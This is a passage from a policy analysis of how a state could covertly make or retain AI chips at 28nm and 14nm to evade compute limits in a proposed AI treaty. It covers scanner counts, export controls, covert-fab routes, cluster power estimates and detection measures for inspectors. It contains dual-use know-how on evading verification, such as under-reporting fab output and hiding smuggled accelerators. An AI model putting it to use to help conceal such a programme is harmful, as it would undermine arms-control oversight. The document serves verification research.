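The estimates so far assume that the state can make its own chips. Older processes use older machines, and governments don't restrict most of the machines in a 28nm fab. But they do restrict the immersion scanners that print the finest patterns at both 28nm and 14nm, and US rules put a 14nm production line in the same category as a 7nm one.

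### How 28nm and 14nm production differ

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one exposure, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows from its optics:

**smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The half-pitch is half the line spacing. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* covers the rest of the process, with a physical minimum of 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm. An immersion scanner puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With *k* at 0.28, the immersion scanner can print lines 80nm apart, compared with 116nm for a dry scanner.

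The closest wires in TSMC's 28nm process are about 90nm apart, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure but a dry scanner can't. In the 16nm process they are 64nm apart, too close to print in one exposure, so the fab has to split the pattern between two masks and expose the layer twice (double patterning). The two exposures must line up to within a few nanometres. A 14nm fab also has to etch tall, narrow fins and coat them evenly on three sides, which takes more precise machines than making flat transistors does.

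| | 28nm | 14nm class |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Yes, with one exposure for most fine layers | Yes, with two exposures for the finest layers |
| EUV scanners | No | No |
| Transistors | Flat | FinFET |
| Etching and deposition | Older machines suffice | More steps and finer control |
| "Advanced-node" under US export rules | No | Yes |

A small fab needs few immersion scanners. If it processed 5,000 wafers a month, as in the cost estimates, and each wafer took 10 immersion exposures at 28nm or 25 at 14nm, it would need 50,000 exposures a month at 28nm or 125,000 at 14nm. A scanner that averaged 100 wafers an hour, including downtime, would complete about 73,000 exposures a month, so one would be enough at 28nm and two at 14nm. That average is modest, since Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives 330 wafers an hour for ASML's current flagship.

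*Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein, estimates that China has 350 immersion scanners in operation. The two scanners a hidden fab needs are 0.6% of that fleet, so an inventory that missed 1% of scanners could miss both.

### Where export controls draw the line

US export regulations count a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it is made with a 16/14nm or newer process, or with any transistor that isn't flat. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses that definition in its equipment rules. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) restricts equipment essential to making advanced-node chips, and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extends these controls to more foreign-made equipment.

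A 28nm process falls outside the definition. A separate US regulation on factory subsidies, eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, classifies logic chips of the 28nm generation or older as legacy. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues classifies 28nm as advanced, so it could not simply adopt the US equipment lists.

The 16/14nm line also applies to foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that a logic chip on such a process is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or an approved packaging company vouches for the chip.

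The bureau had previously told foundries to be suspicious of designs with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it concluded that restricted chips could have fewer transistors, that customers could misstate a chip's speed, and that a packaging company could later combine several smaller dies. The process is easier to verify because a foundry always knows which one it is running. The old transistor threshold would also have missed a large 14nm AI chip, since the V100 has only 21 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the ways to overcome the presumption.

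The presumption doesn't cover 28nm chips, and they may also be too slow to be covered by the separate speed test. The 2023 version of that test multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The lowest threshold for data-centre chips is 1,600, and the 28nm reference chip would score 960 and the 14nm one 3,200. Rules on military customers could still block an order for the 28nm chip, but they depend on knowing who the customer is.

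### Immersion scanners and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands and Japan, home to the only companies that sell immersion scanners on the world market, have their own licensing systems. Japan added immersion scanners to its list of controlled exports in 2023. ASML needs a licence to ship its more advanced immersion models to China, as van Gerven (2026) reports in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, reported in June 2026 that China can still obtain one model, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch controls (*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). That machine can make 7nm chips with repeated exposures, so it can also make 28nm and 14nm chips.

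The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would close this route. It would ban the sale and servicing of "chokepoint" equipment, including immersion scanners, anywhere in a country of concern, according to a summary from Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors. It would also cut off all foreign equipment and technical support to plants run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT. US allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the US acted alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

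The MATCH Act had not become law by the end of November 2026, but it was part of the Senate's defence bill, according to @lithos_graphein. The Dutch government had formally rejected it (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The Dutch prime minister called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump in December (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

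### What a 28nm fab can still buy

Most equipment for a 28nm fab faces no country-wide ban. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), such bans cover only a few very advanced tools. Other US controls depend on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. As of 2024, a Chinese fab that said it would make mature logic chips could import nearly everything else, and Japan and the Netherlands had not matched the US rules on buyers and uses.

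Patel and colleagues argue that nobody can control how a fab uses a machine once it is in the country. They cite two neighbouring SMIC buildings where an automated track carried wafers between them, although only one was on the US restricted list. Inspectors who want to know what a site can make should therefore assess connected or neighbouring buildings together, whatever their owners call them.

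A 2025 US rule would extend export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

All these measures also target particular countries, so they would do nothing to stop a hidden programme in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan or the United States, where companies already have the machines. An agreement that binds every party equally would need its own inventory of equipment.

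### How far Chinese toolmakers could equip a fab

China has the strongest domestic alternative to foreign equipment, although its lithography lags. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic suppliers won 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025. Their share was over 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines were for packaging or old processes. These shares probably understate what a state could do without imports, because fabs often choose a better foreign machine when they can.

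China began producing its own immersion scanners in 2026, after testing a prototype in 2025. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that absorbed teams from two earlier lithography firms. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It had delivered the first five by the end of July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

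The machine reportedly prints 28nm-class patterns in one exposure, but Aishengna hasn't published its speed or its overlay (how accurately it lines up one exposure with another). Poor overlay would hurt a 14nm process much more than a 28nm one. The machine gives China an alternative to ASML, but many of its critical parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays in supplying components.

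The most advanced chipmaking scanner that another Chinese firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), ships is a dry machine for 90nm processes, and no fab has deployed the 28nm machine it announced in 2023. SMEE says that more than 90% of the key components in its scanners are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), but that doesn't show it can supply a working 28nm scanner. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises caution about all such announcements and notes that earlier rumours of a domestic 5nm capability proved false.

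Forecasters disagree about how quickly Chinese scanners will improve. The AI Futures Project compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's machines of 2007. It expects a 2027 version to resemble a 2009 ASML model that could make 28nm chips, and large-scale 7nm production on Chinese scanners in the mid-2030s. The engineer @lithos_graphein is more pessimistic, arguing that even Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, although they are as good as ASML's, and that a Chinese newcomer will therefore struggle as long as fabs can buy from ASML.

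That argument is good for a commercial market but weaker for a hidden fab, which would have no such choice and could tolerate slow machines and wasted wafers. JP Morgan analysts quoted in The Straits Times similarly distinguish a handful of scanners from a tool fit for high-volume manufacturing, but a hidden fab needs only one or two working scanners. Toolmakers improve their machines by running wafers in real fabs, though, so a hidden fab would benefit from years of testing in open ones.

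In early 2026, academics and executives from China's chip industry proposed consolidating a domestically controlled 28nm production chain, making 14nm production stable, and finishing a trial 7nm line that uses only domestic equipment. These goals suggest that work remains at all three nodes. The AI Futures Project links them to the five-year plan running to 2030. A fully domestic 28nm line making small numbers of chips before 2030 is therefore plausible, but a 14nm line is less certain.

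### SMIC's experience at 14nm

SMIC began volume production of 14nm FinFET chips in late 2019, almost two decades after its founding and about five years after TSMC introduced its 16nm process. The Sunway supercomputer alone needed around 100,000 processors built at 14nm. SMIC later reached 7nm, but CSIS attributes this to ASML scanners that SMIC had stockpiled before restrictions took effect.

SMIC has run a 14nm process with foreign machines, but that doesn't show that Chinese machines can replace them. The company also depended on experienced people. The AI Futures Project credits its rise to Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and to the engineers he brought with him. China could draw on people who have already made 14nm chips, but a state without such a team would find it much harder, even with the same machines.

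### What a logic fab does not make

A fab that prints logic chips depends on several other industries, and older nodes make some of them easier to do without.

| Input | What it does | Position for a 28nm or 14nm programme |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Records the pattern on the wafer | Mostly Japanese; Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the immersion type |
| Masks | Carry the pattern for each exposure | Each chip design needs its own set, and double patterning adds more |
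| Design software | Turns a circuit into mask patterns | Three firms based in the United States dominate, though older versions suffice |
| DRAM | Holds the model and working data | Ordinary memory is a mass-market product |
| Packaging | Connects and protects the dies | Widely available unless the design needs HBM or bonded memory |
| Spare parts and service | Keep the machines running | Mostly from the original makers |

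Photoresist is probably the tightest constraint of these. The market share in the table comes from James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Resist usually keeps for less than a year in cold storage, so a fab needs regular deliveries. But at 2 millilitres per exposure, the 14nm fab above would use only about 250 litres of immersion resist a month, which trade statistics would not reveal. A verifier would need sales records from the few companies that make the resist.

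Memory is less of an obstacle than it is for leading AI chips, which depend on scarce HBM. CXMT is three to four years behind the global leaders, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, but a slower processor doesn't need the best memory. However, a design with DRAM bonded directly to its logic would need a memory factory's cooperation, because whole memory wafers would have to be made to match the logic.

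The largest dispute is about servicing. Patel and colleagues judged in 2024 that if the United States controlled every tool with any American content, including its servicing, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped and might stop working within six months. @lithos_graphein thinks a servicing ban would backfire, because Aishengna would be free to maintain and take apart 350 ASML scanners and to collect operating data that the fabs themselves can't access, which would help it build its own scanners. Both predictions may be right, because output could fall sharply at first and Chinese machines could improve later.

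A servicing ban could also deprive inspectors of information. A manufacturer that maintains a scanner knows where it is and whether it is running. If an agreement allowed parts and repairs only at declared sites, inspectors could investigate any machine that dropped out of the service records. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing for a ban by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts. Maintenance done that way does not appear in the manufacturer's records.

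### Could a state hide the fab?

Scher and Thiergart say that building a chip supply chain in secret appears very difficult, and that international rules backed by whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. They point out that fewer than 20 fabs are needed to make AI chips, and that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication.

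Both points are weaker for mature nodes. Many more fabs run 28nm processes, and companies have trained engineers on them since about 2011. A state with a chip industry would also not need a secret supply chain, because it could supply a hidden production line with machines and materials that its legal factories buy every month. For a state with no such industry, Scher and Thiergart's judgement still looks right at 28nm.

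*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* distinguishes three ways to make chips secretly, each with its own countermeasures:

- **Under-reporting output at a declared fab.** This needs no new machines, which makes it the most worrying route at mature nodes. The 2,100 wafers for a 10²⁶ FLOP programme at 14nm would take a fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month about three days.
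- **Running undeclared machines at a declared fab.** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests checking the building against its design to find secret rooms, and monitoring what the fab buys.
- **Building an undeclared fab.** Satellites and other national intelligence could look for construction, while inspectors monitor sales by equipment and material suppliers.

At a declared fab that also makes ordinary products, inspectors would have to examine samples for dies full of repeated matrix circuits, because counting wafers would not be enough.

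Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect simpler hidden fabs to become feasible as compute thresholds fall. These fabs would still be larger and easier to detect than the clusters they supply, so they expect clusters to become harder to find than fabs.

A 28nm or 14nm fab can't make frontier chips, but some proposed compute limits are low enough for older chips to matter. A year-long run at the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 530 of the 14nm reference chips. A useful hidden fab may be feasible now for a state that already has 14nm machines and engineers.

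Whether the fab is easier to find than the cluster depends on the size of the run. If each wafer takes 1 to 1.5 megawatt-hours of electricity to process, a fab making 5,000 wafers a month draws 7 to 10 MW. A 14nm cluster draws less than that for a year-long run of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, so Koopmanschap and Barten are right to rank the fab as easier to find. At 10²⁶ FLOP the cluster draws about 70 MW, which makes it easier to find than the fab, judging by power use alone.

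A fab has other signs, such as water purification plants, tanks of industrial gases and hazardous waste. Legal chip factories have them too, so these signs help to find a fab but don't show what it makes. Finding a fab gives earlier warning than finding the cluster, because the fab has to operate first. For planning, it is reasonable to assume that a small fab needs 1,000 staff, two and a half years to build and equip, and another year to reach the 60% yield used in the cost estimates. However, the state can close the fab once it has made enough chips.

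Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, later steps such as packaging, and key inputs such as EUV machines. A mature-node programme can avoid HBM and EUV, so monitoring would also need to cover immersion scanners and their photoresist. They also worry that a country could build up chip factories under an agreement and then withdraw, because the factories could supply it with chips for many years. Many countries already have mature-node factories.

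Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which looks like the most promising measure against a hidden 28nm or 14nm fab. ASML has about 98.7% of the immersion scanner market, so its sales and service records would account for nearly every scanner an inspector has to find. Those records won't include Aishengna's scanners. If Aishengna does make 20 in 2027, an inventory based on foreign suppliers' records would miss enough scanners for at least ten small 14nm fabs, unless China declared them.

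## Worked estimates for a hidden chip programme

A 14nm fab that processes 5,000 wafers a month could make the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days at its normal rate. The state would then have to pay for the cluster, power it and keep it running long enough to finish the run. The estimates below combine these requirements for a six-month run, using the central figures derived earlier for speed, utilisation, power and cost.

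### One cell, step by step

Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on V100-class chips.

1. **Work per chip.** Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds. At its peak of 125 trillion operations per second, one chip would complete 1.97 × 10²¹ operations.
2. **Number of chips.** At 30% utilisation, the run needs 16,900 chips. But the central utilisation for a cluster of that size is 20%, which raises the number to 25,400.
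3. **Power.** Each chip draws 300 watts. Multiplying by 1.74 for servers and network, and by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and power conversion, gives 626 to 731 watts per chip, or 16 to 19 MW for the site.
4. **Cost.** Each chip costs $2,900 with its share of servers and network, and uses about $230 of electricity in six months. The total is $79 million.
5. **Wafers.** At 38 usable dies per wafer, the fab has to process about 670 wafers.

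### The combined table

The same steps give the other eleven cells.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chip | Utilisation | Chips | Site power (MW) | Cluster and electricity | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | V100-class, 12nm | 30% | 1,700 | 1.1–1.2 | $5 million | 45 |
| | New 14nm | 30% | 1,060 | 0.9–1.0 | $3 million | 28 |
| | New 28nm | 30% | 3,500 | 2.9–3.4 | $11 million | 93 |
| 10²⁵ | V100-class, 12nm | 20% | 25,400 | 16–19 | $79 million | 670 |
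| | New 14nm | 20% | 15,900 | 13–15 | $51 million | 420 |
| | New 28nm | 20% | 52,900 | 44–52 | $170 million | 1,400 |
| 10²⁶ | V100-class, 12nm | 10% | 507,000 | 320–370 | $1.6 billion | 13,400 |
| | New 14nm | 10% | 317,000 | 265–310 | $1.0 billion | 8,300 |
| | New 28nm | 10% | 1.1 million | 880–1,030 | $3.3 billion | 27,800 |
| 10²⁷ | V100-class, 12nm | 10% | 5.1 million | 3,200–3,700 | $16 billion | 134,000 |
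| | New 14nm | 10% | 3.2 million | 2,600–3,100 | $10 billion | 83,000 |
| | New 28nm | 10% | 10.6 million | 8,800–10,300 | $33 billion | 278,000 |

A new fab and chip design would add about $2.2 billion to each 12nm and 14nm figure, and $1.6 billion to each 28nm figure. Buildings and cooling equipment would cost extra.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, all three chips are good enough. Each cluster draws less than 4 MW, well under the 10 MW at which satellite detection has worked, and needs fewer than 100 wafers. The 14nm cluster is also near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues define as large-scale computing, which is thousands of AI chips running for multiple months.

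At 10²⁵ FLOP, the hardware is still cheap for a government, but every cluster exceeds 10 MW. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the 14nm cluster would have about 300,000 chips, and the site would draw over 250 MW. By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the leading machines of early 2025 at the scale of 100,000 chips. The chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take the 5,000-wafer fab 17 months to make at 14nm and more than four and a half years at 28nm. The run would then need the output of several large power stations, so it is out of reach for a hidden programme.

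The steps between utilisation bands are coarse. At 30% utilisation, a programme would need 10,600 of the 14nm chips for 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just above the band's boundary, so the true number probably lies between that and 15,900. If a programme could sustain 30% utilisation with any number of chips, it would need about 17,000 V100-class chips and 11 to 12 MW for 10²⁵ FLOP, and 170,000 chips and 106 to 124 MW for 10²⁶.

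### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies the estimates for the 14nm chip, using the low and high utilisation for each cluster size. It assumes that the energy per operation stays constant when the chip's speed changes.

| Change | 10²⁵ FLOP: chips | 10²⁵ FLOP: MW | 10²⁶ FLOP: chips | 10²⁶ FLOP: MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,900 | 13–15 | 317,000 | 265–310 |
| Low utilisation | 31,700 | 26–31 | 634,000 | 530–620 |
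| High utilisation | 6,300 | 5–6 | 91,000 | 76–88 |
| Three-month run | 31,700 | 26–31 | 634,000 | 530–620 |
| One-year run | 5,300 | 4–5 | 79,000 | 66–77 |
| Slow chip (130 trillion operations per second) | 24,400 | 13–15 | 488,000 | 265–310 |
| Fast chip (400 trillion) | 5,300 | 9–10 | 79,000 | 130–155 |
| Threefold yearly algorithmic progress for 3.5 years | 230 | 0.2 | 2,300 | 2 |

Algorithmic progress affects the conclusion most. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year during the three and a half years it takes to set up a small fab, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²⁴, and the cluster's power draw would fall from over 250 MW to about 2 MW. If the computing needed only halved each year, the low end of the published estimates, the cluster would still draw only 8 to 9 MW. These reductions do not help a state that wants to keep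 up with the frontier.

Changing either the run length or the utilisation can move a 10²⁵ FLOP run above or below 10 MW, but neither change brings a 10²⁶ FLOP run below that threshold. In these cases, doubling the run length more than halves the size of the cluster needed, because a smaller cluster also wastes a smaller share of its time.

Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed more than they would reduce the site's power or wafer use. A chip that does twice as many operations per second with the same transistors also draws about twice the power, so the site's power falls only through better utilisation. TrendForce reports 520 trillion operations per second for Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000. At that speed and 30% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP would take 4,100 chips and 10²⁶ would take 41,000. The cluster for 10²⁵ FLOP would still draw 7 to 12 MW. Using the DF1000 would not save wafers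 either, since each one probably contains more than one full-size die's worth of logic. At the 120 trillion operations per second that Tom's Hardware reported for Wei Shaojun's 2025 design, and 20% utilisation, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 26,400 chips.

Memory supply has the least effect. The 14nm chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need about 0.5 petabytes of HBM, at 32 gigabytes each. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM could equip 240,000 Huawei accelerators with 96 gigabytes each in 2026. That is 23 petabytes in total, of which the programme would take about 2%. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 44%, which other users would notice, so a programme of that size would have a strong reason to use ordinary memory instead of HBM. With its bandwidth halved to 0.8 TB/s, the chip would still have more bandwidth per unit of computing than an H100.

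### How long a run can sensibly last

A longer run needs fewer chips, but a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it finishes. Suppose a state's chips are ready and it needs a model by a fixed date. If it delays the start, it loses computing time but can begin with better algorithms. When the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the two effects balance at:

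**best run length in years = 1 ÷ ln(r)**

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 30 months |
| 2× | 17 months |
| 3× | 11 months |
| 10× | 5 months |

This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The formula assumes that the chips do nothing useful before the run and that the engineers can't improve their methods once it starts. Gopher took 38 days and LaMDA took 58, but their developers were competing to release models and could get more chips to finish sooner. A hidden programme has more reason to accept a slow run on a small cluster. A year is therefore a safer planning assumption for a verifier than six months. Over a year, a 14nm run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 4 to 5 MW.

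An agreement that slowed algorithmic progress would make even longer runs sensible. Scher and colleagues consider it somewhat impractical for a cluster at their size limit to spend two years reaching the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the research restrictions in their draft slowed algorithmic progress to 1.6-fold a year, a two-year run would be close to the best length.

### Common errors in these estimates

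Analysts who treat the frontier as the only threshold usually express a state's computing as a share of NVIDIA's or the world's. Epoch AI's finding that Huawei will produce less than 4% of NVIDIA's computing in 2026 is useful for judging a race, but that 4% is 880,000 H100-equivalents. At only 10% utilisation, they could complete 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, more than any of the proposed agreements would allow. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days with 27 million H100-equivalents. The smallest run in the combined table is 300,000 times smaller than that and would still reach the limit in the Scher draft.

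Another error is to treat a chip's peak speed as the speed it delivers in use. This happens when an estimate multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and running time without adjusting for utilisation. Comparisons between chips can have the same problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's, which is less than the 910C's rated speed implies.

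Estimates that count logic but not memory greatly understate the cost of old-node computing, so a figure taken straight from wafer prices is suspect. The dies for the 14nm cluster at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $1.9 million, while the working cluster and its electricity would cost $51 million. Memory alone would cost four times as much as the dies.

An estimate based only on transistor density leaves out other factors that affect a chip's speed. TSMC's 3nm process packs transistors about twice as densely as the best process at SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's Ascend 950. NVIDIA's B300 uses an older TSMC process, so its density advantage over the Ascend is smaller, but its peak 4-bit speed is 6.75 times as high. Epoch AI attributes the gap to die area, clock speed, power and circuit design as well as density.

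Prices with large profit margins distort the comparison in a different way, because the gap then depends on what each seller can charge. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for NVIDIA's B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. At those prices, the B300 has 3.4 times the 4-bit speed per dollar, which is half its lead in speed, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. A state that makes its own chips pays neither price. An analyst can test for this error by checking whether the ranking changes when production costs replace prices.

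### Keeping old chips instead of making new ones

A state could avoid building a fab by leaving some of its existing accelerators out of its declaration when an agreement begins. Newer chips would be the most useful. At 30% utilisation, 2,100 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, using 3 to 4 MW. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time at 20% utilisation would take 32,000 H100s and 47 to 55 MW.

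The supply of such chips may be large. Koopmanschap and Barten list 1.12 million AI chips as attributed to China but not traced to a specific company, though they expect further tracing to leave only about a million unexplained worldwide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Allegations in indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of them. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on the detection rate for smuggling, which ranges from 10% to 80% in the model.

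A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 32,000 H100s, about 5% of the median estimate of smuggled chips. Companies presumably hold many of these chips and use them openly, so a government would have to collect them without leaving evidence.

States could also prepare before signing an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort begun a year beforehand could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate is quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's post about its scenario for a negotiated slowdown. The median, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in less than three months at 10% utilisation.

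Retired chips also matter. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, finds that past generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, but chips that are no longer competitive at the frontier can still reach a fixed compute threshold. For example, Summit's 27,648 V100s could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about six months at 20% utilisation. Scher and colleagues would therefore count broken, surplus and retired AI chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and would ban salvaging parts without permission.

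| | Undeclared H100s | Hidden 14nm fab |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the first run could start | Months | About three and a half years |
| Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP in six months | 2,100 | 15,900 |
| Site power for that run | 3–4 MW | 13–15 MW |
| Supply after the agreement starts | Fixed, then shrinking as chips fail | Continues while the fab runs |
| Best evidence for inspectors | Sales records, accounts and interviews with owners | Scanner records, photoresist sales and fab staff |

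If a state already has thousands of modern accelerators, keeping some back is faster, cheaper and easier to hide than building a fab, so the first inspections under an agreement should concentrate on that stock. A fab becomes attractive if inspectors count existing chips thoroughly, if the state never had many good chips, or if it expects the agreement to last for decades.

A hidden fab would also undo an advantage of tracking new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement starts. If an undeclared fab were operating, they would have to keep searching.

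### Where a rule could draw the line

Negotiators could define the chips or factories that an agreement covers in at least five ways.

| Cut-off | What it catches | What it misses | Burden on ordinary industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node, at 28nm or better | All three reference chips, whatever their design | Chips on 40nm and older processes | Makers of phone, car and household chips |
| Speed per chip | Large accelerators on any node | Many small chips working together | Gaming and workstation graphics, if the limit is low |
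| Speed per area | Efficient AI chips, even when split into small dies | 28nm accelerators, unless the limit also covers car chips | Makers of efficient chips for cars and phones |
| Memory bandwidth | Chips with HBM or bonded DRAM, such as the DF1000 | Sunway's processors and slow 28nm accelerators | Graphics cards and scientific processors |
| Manufacturing tools | New fabs and undeclared production lines | Chips already made, and hidden output from declared fabs | Every fab with immersion scanners, including memory makers |

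A node cut-off is the easiest to apply at a factory, but it is very broad. The Scher draft limits the burden by letting its parties trade non-AI chips freely with each other and requiring authorisation only for sales to outsiders. Inspectors would still have to check that a fab licensed to make household chips wasn't also making accelerators. Scher and Thiergart rate continuous monitoring of fabs, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. Extending this monitoring to 28nm fabs would add many more sites to the few that make leading AI chips.

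Rules based on chip speed can target AI more directly. The table below gives the score used in the US export rules (peak speed multiplied by bit length) and that score divided by die area.

| Chip | Speed score | Score per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 5nm class | 15,824 | 19 |
| New 14nm design | 3,200 | 3.9 |
| V100, 12nm | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| Tesla's self-driving chip, 14nm | 592 | 2.3 |
| New 28nm design | 960 | 1.2 |

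A limit of 800 per chip would cover all three reference chips and exempt Tesla's. But a designer could divide the 28nm accelerator into four chiplets that score 240 each, and a packaging plant could join them later. Export controls already use speed thresholds far below the performance of the newest chips. The Institute for Progress calculates that the B30A, a Blackwell chip proposed for sale to China, would exceed the US thresholds more than 18-fold. The added burden of a lower limit would therefore fall only on modest chips.

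A limit on speed per area would close that loophole, because splitting a chip doesn't change its speed per area. However, Tesla's car chip has almost twice the speed per area of the 28nm accelerator, so any limit low enough to cover the accelerator would also cover Tesla's chip. A designer could also lower a chip's speed per area by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, which would add little expense because a full-size 14nm die costs about $120.

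Memory rules work best against the current generation of leading chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US companies can't sell HBM3e, a recent version of high-bandwidth memory, to China on its own. HBM3e also comes inside finished accelerators such as NVIDIA's H200, so a rule has to cover those too. Bandwidth limits work poorly for mature nodes, because a limit low enough to cover a 28nm accelerator, at about 0.2 TB/s, would also cover many ordinary graphics cards.

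Total memory is more useful when the rule applies to a cluster. The Scher draft covers any cluster that exceeds the combined speed of 16 H100s or their combined accelerator memory of 1,280 gigabytes. A cluster would need 80 of the new 14nm chips, 127 V100s or 264 of the 28nm chips to exceed the speed limit, but at 32 gigabytes per chip, 41 of any of them would exceed the memory limit. The speed limit is still needed for designs like Groq's 14nm chip, which has so little memory that more than 5,500 would fit under the memory limit.

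Of the five options, only tool controls can stop a hidden fab before it makes anything. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting critical equipment such as EUV machines and materials such as silicon wafers, and watching for new fab construction. For mature nodes, immersion scanners are a better target for restriction than EUV machines or wafers, because a 14nm line doesn't use EUV and every chipmaker buys wafers.

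A workable rule would use the 28nm node to determine which factories inspectors visit, an inventory of immersion scanners to help them find undeclared factories, and combined speed and memory to determine which clusters a state has to declare. The most disruptive provision in the Scher draft would need a narrower trigger. It halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible, and it extends monitoring to any plant "potentially producing" AI chips. At 28nm, that description could fit a factory that has only ever made chips for cars and televisions. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex.
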